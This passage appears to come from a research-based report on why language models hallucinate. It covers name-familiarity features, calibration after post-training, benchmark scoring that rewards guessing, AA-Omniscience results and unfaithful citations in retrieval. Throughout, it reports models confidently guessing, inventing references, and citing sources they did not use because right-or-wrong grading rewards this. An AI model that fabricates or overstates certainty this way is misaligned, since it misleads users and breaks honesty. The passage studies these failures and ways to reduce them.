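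The same two features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name. The "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Similar features appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength in the chat version of Gemma while it answered 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest version refuse almost every time, and could make it refuse even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.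 The "unknown" feature also appears to interfere with recall by weakening the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the question.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so the model had already learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining. Post-training apparently connected that distinction to refusal.

Anthropic's researchers have described how familiarity with a name affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. When the model continues a sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it writes pickleball, but when asked as an assistant, it apologises and says it has no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, active by default when a user makes a request to the assistant, causes the refusal. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known" features, which suppress the "can't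 answer" features, allowing the model to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

This account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions, but they compared them with equally strong interventions on random features, which makes it less likely that any large disturbance would produce the same result.

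### Half-familiar names

The "known" signal depends on the name, so it can be active even when the model lacks the particular fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known, it said it could not name one with confidence.

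In the Karpathy case, some of the "known" features were weakly active. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused. They tentatively suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and so did not refuse, even though it could not recall a paper of his. It then gave the most plausible title from his field, which was a very famous one.

The mechanism may also help explain why models invent so many references, which the singleton bound does not explain. A researcher's name can appear in thousands of documents while each of their papers appears in far fewer, so a model will recognise many people whose papers it cannot list. If this is right, the riskiest questions are those about a minor detail of a fairly well-known person, since a model is more likely to refuse a question about someone completely unknown.

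A model can also recognize a name and answer with a false fact it has stored. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Ferrando and colleagues' approach to Arabic. In Arabic, the small Gemma model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The recognition features still control whether it answers, even though the stored fact is wrong.

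### Missing facts and facts that models fail to use

Rarity may not explain every wrong answer, because a model sometimes seems to have learned something of the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) put 500 PopQA questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model was about to start its answer with the wrong token, they searched its middle layers for the first token of the right answer. A classifier trained for this found it in 27–31% of failures, compared with 10–15% for one trained on random labels. By this measure, roughly 14–21% of failures contained some trace of the right answer beyond what chance would produce. Two other methods gave rates of 23–43%, but all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures.

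In a further test, Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's score to the level typical of correct answers. The models then began with the right token in 83–92% of the cases they had previously failed, but only 31–38% of the full answers were correct. The edit also worked when the middle layers had shown no trace of the answer, so its success is not evidence of hidden knowledge. A chatbot could not use the edit, because making it requires already knowing the answer.

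The researchers' best evidence that rarity alone does not explain the failures comes from 18 to 45 cases per model in which the model answered a question correctly in one layout but not in another. The training data was the same for both layouts, so it cannot explain the difference. Frequency still played some part. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average internal state already favored the wrong token, and it generally favored common tokens over rare ones. But when the researchers removed the direction associated with frequency, the right token ranked first in only 2–5% of failures.

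Another challenge is the argument that a model's architecture starts errors and its data only amplifies them. The argument is that attention retrieves associations whether or not they are true, training does not reward truth, and a model that writes from left to right has to build on its first mistake. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested parts of this by comparing Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which use a different mechanism but learned from the same corpus. The largest Pythia and the largest Mamba each answered only 3 of 200 hard factual questions correctly. So changing the architecture did not noticeably help with rare facts, although scores this close to zero could hide a small effect.

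Architecture did matter when the researchers put a false statement in the prompt. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the largest Mamba in 566. To test the effect of a first mistake, the researchers took 111 wrong answers from three assistants and replaced the first false fact in each. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with further errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different false fact reduced it by about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the assistants were right in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the early mistake had not kept them from giving an answer they knew.

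Sadi and colleagues conclude that errors on such questions start from missing knowledge, and that their results do not support the strong claim about architecture. They did not vary the training data. Kandpal and colleagues did so by removing documents while keeping the architecture the same, and this produced new errors, so gaps in the data can cause errors as well as amplify them.

How often each cause applies depends on the questions. Tong and colleagues sorted Llama 3.1 8B's errors by testing what the model could answer separately and whether its answers changed when questions were repeated. On ordinary trivia, they attributed 85% of errors to missing or wrong knowledge and 11% to a misleading association in the question. On the pairs of similar scientists, which Hu and colleagues had designed to mislead, the figures were 48% and 35%. The sorting rules differed between the two tests,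 so these percentages are only a rough guide.

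## How grading and post-training produce an assured tone

Some models have internal features that respond to unfamiliar names, and the probability a model assigns to its own answer helps predict whether that answer is wrong. Readers see neither signal, so they learn of the uncertainty only if the answer's wording conveys it, which depends largely on post-training.

### Calibration before and after post-training

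To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, group them by the model's confidence, and work out what share of each group is right. The table shows two imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 500 | 95% | 75% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It is zero for the first model and 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.19 for the second.

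OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the loss of calibration mentioned earlier. On a set of MMLU questions, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. The report measured confidence as the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. A chatbot's user never sees these probabilities.

Training on graded answers can cause such a change even if nobody wants a bolder model. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points on average. A model that always picks A scores 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of picking A toward 100%, while A's chance of being right stays at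 60%. Pretraining has no such effect, because the average −log p penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 60%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested how rewards affect calibration in models that reason step by step. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards hurt calibration on kinds of questions not used in training. In the alternative, the model stated a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right and −q² if it was wrong. A model with a chance p of being right gets the highest average reward, p², by stating q = p, so both accuracy and accurate confidence are rewarded. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary rewards and 0.03 with the new ones, at almost the same accuracy. Post-training therefore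 doesn't have to damage calibration, but it often will if the reward ignores confidence.

Human ratings also affect the wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined datasets of rated answers that developers use in post-training and found that the raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, but developers still rely on ratings, and a rater who can't check a date has to judge the answer mostly by how it sounds.

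### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining however small p is. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

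Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines to answer those 30 and scores 70. The second always guesses and scores about 73, so a leaderboard would rank it higher even though it makes about 27 false statements.

The same scoring encourages false precision. A model that can narrow a birthday down to autumn gets no points for answering "autumn", but it might get one for "September 30". Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than declining to answer when a search finds nothing useful.

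Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, where a model's software patch has to pass tests. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

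This is why the researchers doubt that more hallucination tests will help. A model that declines to answer more often may do well on one such test but lose points on the nine others. Other bad habits are easier to remove. A single test can discourage a model from starting too many answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

### Charging for wrong answers

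Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers in the mainstream benchmarks and to state the penalty in the instructions. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a chance p of being right is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores an average of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3, or 0.20 points. At 75% the average is 0, and at 70% it is −0.20.

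The table applies the rule to the two models from the example above.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | −8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −170 |

Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Examiners tell students the rule in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want the same for models. If the penalty were hidden, the rule chosen would determine whether a model that guesses often outscored one that often declines, and developers would argue about which rule is fair. If the threshold is stated, a model does best at any threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds it. The researchers call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by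 raising the threshold and seeing whether the model makes fewer errors, without asking it for a probability.

### Objections to the argument

The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of today's guessing they caused. Developers use benchmarks mainly to compare models, and may train the models on quite different rewards. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both kinds of scoring. Damani and colleagues' experiment comes closer to that comparison, and its results support the argument, although its models reported their confidence instead of declining to answer.

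Penalties also suit some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, argues in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in programming. This conflicts with the proposal to add thresholds to SWE-bench. A failed patch does little harm if automatic tests catch it, so a threshold near zero may be right for SWE-bench, but no such tests would catch a wrong date in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which varies with the question and the user. They also concede that sorting answers into "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, omitted details and requests for clarification.

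Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, which would mean that no scoring rule could prevent it. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so a model that must say yes or no will be wrong infinitely many times. The proof doesn't apply to a model that can also say "I don't know", although such a model leaves some questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues also list grading that rewards confident fabrication as a separate cause of hallucination, and that cause can be removed.

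### AA-Omniscience, a test with a penalty

Artificial Analysis released its benchmark in November 2025, two months after the paper by Kalai and colleagues. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax law to Python libraries. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

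Another model sorts the answers into right (c), partly right (p), wrong (i) and not attempted (a). The benchmark then reports three figures:

- accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A hallucination rate of 50% means that a model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of its answers are false. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can therefore have a high hallucination rate but make few errors.

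The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, which is the penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%, although the instructions don't mention a threshold. Hedged answers earn no points. In one grading example, a model admits that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but offers two names, one of them correct. The grader has to mark this as not attempted. If the model had given the correct name without the admission, it would have scored a point.

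The shares of wrong answers in the next table are calculated from the published figures. The last column shows what the index would be with a 3-point deduction for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Index | Index at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 | −58 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 | −78 |
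| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 | −50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026, new questions) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 | 43 |

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it was wrong on about half of all the questions. Deducting 3 points for each wrong answer would have put Claude 4.5 Haiku first among the four 2025 models in the table, even though it gave less than half as many correct answers as the others. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of the 36, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a flaw. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.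 Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead.

### Progress since the launch

The best score on this test's original questions rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to about 43 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis then replaced them with a set of 3,000. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that it removed questions that had become too easy, among other changes, so old and new scores are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new set, but *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a score of 67.

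Right answers make up 79% of the total, and right answers minus wrong answers is 67%, so wrong answers make up about 12%. The remaining 9% are questions the model declined or got partly right. Out of every 100 questions, then, the model did not get 21 right, and it gave a wrong answer to about 12 of those, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

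The fuller figures for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, confirm that the method works. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions and got 67.2% of the total right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Its wrong answers therefore made up 0.726 × 32.8%, or 23.8%, of the total. The other 9.0% were mostly questions it declined (6.6%), and the rest were partly right (2.4%).

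How often a model is wrong when it answers matters more to users than its hallucination rate. Excluding partly right answers, about 46% of Claude 4.1 Opus's answers were wrong, compared with 13% of Fable 5.2's on a harder set of questions. Both shares would be much lower for everyday questions, because the benchmark selects questions that models find difficult.

Most of this improvement came from higher accuracy, and some newer models have become less likely to decline questions they can't answer correctly. Claude Opus 5 was 7 percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. Compared with Fable 5, Fable 5.1's share of right answers rose by 1.8 points and its share of wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so the two models' scores were level.

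Google's models have moved in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. On the new questions, two versions of Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. Since the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, these two gave wrong answers to less than 5% of all questions. They also scored no higher than 64, so they got at most about two-thirds right. Someone who can easily check an answer might prefer Fable 5.2, which gets more questions right. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29, and Gemini 4 would almost certainly score higher.

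A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%, but a model with only 1.7 billion parameters can't store many obscure facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

### How far the scoring has spread

Artificial Analysis also publishes the Intelligence Index, a composite score for comparing models. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know", and added AA-Omniscience. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%.

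This formula can lower a model's score for learning something. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one question in every hundred that it now declines, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the Intelligence Index. But its 12 wrong answers would then be divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21. That would raise its hallucination rate from 57% to 60% and subtract 0.14 points. The simple index of right minus wrong answers doesn't have this problem.

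Right-or-wrong grading is still common, even where a better score would be easy to compute. In HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions that makes up another 10% of the Intelligence Index, models are asked to give a confidence score with every answer. Artificial Analysis grades only the answer, though it could score the confidence as well without any new questions.

### How readers judge an answer

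Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its wording doesn't reflect its probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions along with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence.

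When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence was also a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A chatbot that explains a guess in three paragraphs may therefore be more convincing than one that gives the same guess in a sentence.

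The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, using phrases of doubt where it was low. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at spotting wrong answers. This is good evidence that the useful information was already in the model and that the default wording failed to convey it. It does not show that a chatbot would choose the right phrases unaided, because the researchers chose the wording using probabilities that users don't have.

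The wording of a hedge matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

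*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a further experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. So people notice some warning signs, but a fluent, consistent explanation gives them none, and newer models contradict themselves less often.

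### When stated confidence helps, and when it misleads

A chatbot's statements of confidence are useful if they help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 13 of them wrong, and hedges 15, including 10 of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only those 15 will find 10 errors. Only 3 errors remain among the other 85 answers, an error rate of under 4%, compared with 13% overall. If the chatbot hedged all 100 answers, the hedges wouldn't help the reader decide which to check. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness because it appears under every answer, whether the question is about the date of Darwin's book or the date of the chapel organ.

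Selective hedging may make the 3 remaining errors more harmful than they would be in a less trusted system's answers, because someone who has learned that a chatbot usually admits doubt has more reason to believe it when it doesn't. The experiments on hedging do not test this. Doing so would require following the same users over weeks or months.

A model's confidence is most misleading when its corpus is wrong or one-sided. If the corpus repeats a false claim far more often than it corrects it, a model that has learned the claim and been trained to state its confidence honestly would report near certainty. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training data, but that post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

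Developers can correct only the errors they know about, and calibration tests can check a model's confidence only on questions with an agreed answer, such as exam questions and published figures. A model could pass all of these tests and still be confidently wrong about a government's record that one country's newspapers describe in the same scripted phrases. Its confidence depends partly on how consistently its training text supports a claim, and a hundred copies of one article support it very consistently. Readers have to see where an answer came from to tell whether it rests on a hundred independent sources or only one.

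## Why an answer does not carry its sources

A model that answers from memory cannot show its sources, because training keeps no record of them. For example, when a developer prepares pages that give the publication date of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, software cuts each page into tokens and typically packs several pages into one training sequence. A marker separates the pages, but the sequence usually omits a page's address and publisher unless the page's own text includes them.

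The finished weights keep only the sum of the small changes made by each batch of text. Many different sets of changes would add up to the same sum, so nobody can work back from it to the pages. Even a perfect record would be unwieldy, because a sentence giving Darwin's date draws on the pages that state the date and on the far larger number from which the model learned how English sentences work.

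Adding a source label to each page would not be enough, because the model must also learn to connect the label with the facts. A model learns to predict what comes next, so a label at the top of a page teaches it to predict the page from the label, but citing requires it to predict the label from the facts. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, blame models' unreliable citations on standard pretraining, which is not designed to support attribution.

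A search engine stores each page's address alongside its words, so every result comes with its source. An encyclopedia editor adds a footnote while the source is at hand. The footnote may be wrong, but the link between the text and its source exists before any reader asks for it. With a language model, someone has to reconstruct that link afterwards.

### Asking the model where it learned something

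If a user asks a chatbot where it learned the date of a chapel organ, it writes the reply the same way it wrote the date, by predicting tokens. It has no log of its training to check. "From a history of the parish" is a likely answer, whether or not the model was trained on one, because parish histories often contain such dates.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer questions from memory and name a supporting document for each statement. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations matched the paper behind the question. Some may have been to another paper that also supported the answer, which this scoring would count as wrong. On questions from Wikipedia, 23% of its citations supported the statement. Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because their titles are usually the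 names of their subjects, so a model can often guess them.

### Invented references

A model can also name a source that does not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces the research on this to a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder. They had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Many of the invented references combined a real author with a title that doesn't exist. This fits the earlier suggestion that models recognise many researchers whose papers they cannot recall.

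Later models still invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes GhostCite, a study of 375,000 references that 13 models produced across 40 fields. The share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%.

Some of these references end up in published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two studies that counted them. One, in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The other estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in four collections of papers in 2025. It looked for titles missing from the major databases and compared their frequency with the rate before language models came into use. Chatbots may not have produced all of these references, since the *Lancet* study also lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research)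 and deliberate manipulation as possible causes.

Even specialists in language models miss invented references. An audit of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing found at least one invented reference in 0.28% of the 2024 papers and in 2.59% of the 2025 papers, about nine times the share. In GhostCite's survey of researchers, 87% said they always verify references from AI, but 42% admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

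### Whether cited pages support the answer

With retrieval, the system adds numbered passages to the prompt, and the model writes a passage's number after a claim. This largely prevents invented sources, since software can check that the number belongs to a real passage. But the model predicts the number the same way it predicts the words of the claim, so the passage may not support the claim.

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged the assistants' answers to questions about news. They found significant problems in 45% of answers and sourcing problems in 31%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing,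 so the averages are a poor guide to the other three assistants. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test and have probably changed again. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that 10% of people surveyed used chatbots for news.

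Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test in which Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher and other details. Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* reports that the test used 1,600 queries. The tools answered more than 60% of them incorrectly and, according to Fortune (2025), rarely admitted uncertainty. Each query had a known source, so the errors are clear. But people seldom ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the figure does not measure how often everyday citations are wrong.

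More recent evidence covers Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on 4,326 searches that the start-up Oumi analysed for the *New York Times* in late 2025 and again in early 2026. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the two rounds. The last two rows of the table below are derived from the published figures.

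| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| All answers that were correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| All answers that were correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. Google says the study has "serious holes". Oumi used its own model to judge support sentence by sentence. A page that supports most of an answer still fails this test, so the 56% figure does not mean that the links were useless.

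Systems that write longer reports have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of AI research agents, warns that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a ten-week test by the British fact-checking charity, found that chatbots answered many questions accurately but attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

### A source that agrees and a source that was used

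A passage can support a claim without having caused the model to make it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, it may have taken the answer from that page, or it may have produced it from its training data and then found a page that agreed. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation, and readers can't distinguish it from the first because they see the same answer and citation in both.

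Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere built for retrieval. It first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers took short phrases the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to documents that gave no evidence for the claim. The model cited 12% of the altered documents that were random, 57% of those it had previously judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had previously cited for something else.

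The results show that the model often picks citations by matching words. They are weaker evidence that its answers came from memory, because the model could have taken a fact from one document and cited another that contained the same phrase.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had relied on memory.

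Six open models relied on memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89–100% of their claims from memory, even though the researchers had removed the claimed number from every passage.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included the number in the passage, noted that it conflicted with a number the model had learned, and questioned the source. Such an answer is more useful because it gives readers a reason to check the number.

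An automatic checker that compared claims with passages did no better than chance at detecting when a model had relied on memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But the edited passages in their test contradicted the model, so a better checker should have detected the wrong date. In ordinary use, memory and passage usually agree, and then checking whether the passage supports the claim cannot show which one the model used.

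To test ways of detecting the problem without editing the passages, the method needs token probabilities, which leading commercial models do not provide. The rates therefore come from small models answering questions with numbers in them, and may not apply to current chatbots.

### How learned slant affects a retrieved answer

A model that retrieves documents may use the same weights that hold its learned associations to write the search query, choose results, select facts and word the summary. The earlier tests with state media showed that the choice of outlets changes an answer, but the model's own leanings can still affect the answer when the documents are balanced.

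Experimental evidence suggests that what a model has learned affects how it treats a document. In Abbas and colleagues' test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model overrode passages more often when they looked less plausible. It stuck to its memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. For the 220 claims where the model could give the right number without any passages, it still usually followed the passage, but it relied on memory for 13.2% of them, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

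*MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious ones that have the same structure and questions. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, which suggests that part of their success with real documents came from memory.

A model that overrides a source it finds implausible is helpful when the source is wrong, but does harm when its sense of what is plausible came from a one-sided corpus. A model that learned about a government mainly from scripted news might treat an accurate critical report as implausible. This is an inference from tests on dates and other facts, since neither study measured political slant in summaries.

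Instructions to cite everything can make this influence harder to see. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how the presentation of documents affects citations, uses instructions that imitate those of a commercial search product. They tell the model to use only the documents provided and to cite every factual sentence. If the model adds a claim from memory, the instructions give it no way to mark that claim. Wallat and colleagues argue that the model should name itself as the source or leave the citation out.

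### Training a model to cite its corpus

Khalifa and colleagues tried to make a model learn its sources during training. They wrote 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people, gave each document a label, and continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then trained the model to answer questions and give the label of the supporting document. They used half of the documents for this stage and tested the model on the other half.

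A single label at the start or end of a document worked poorly, because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to individual facts. When the label followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of correctly answered questions. Labeling every sentence increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single label at the end also worked if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the label, but that made every answer longer. Both methods also required training on several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order.

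In these experiments each fact appeared in only one document, so the supporting document was also the origin. Huang and colleagues tested real text, where facts are paraphrased and repeated. Their corpus combined Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers with documents the models had never seen. Their method, active indexing, uses other models to write questions and answers that link each document's title to its facts in both directions. The table shows the share of correct citations for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

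| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only taught to cite | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title after each section of text | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Placing the label after each fact, which had worked on invented biographies, barely helped with scientific papers. Active indexing helped much more, but about two-thirds of its citations were still wrong. All the trained models could choose only from a list of real titles, so their wrong citations were real papers rather than invented ones.

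After more passes over the new documents, the model could name a document from its full text 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%. But when it had only the question and its own answer, its success rate fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Memorising which title belongs to a text is therefore different from knowing which text a fact came from.

Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens to a corpus of 390 million, about seven times the original. At that ratio, indexing the whole Olmo 3 training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens would add more than 40 trillion. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting active indexing to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 2.5 billion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix, so indexing them would add about 18 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the mix.

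That would be feasible, and the citations would still be useful, but they would no longer identify where the model learned a claim. For example, a model that learned a claim from a thousand web pages would cite the Wikipedia article that agrees with it.

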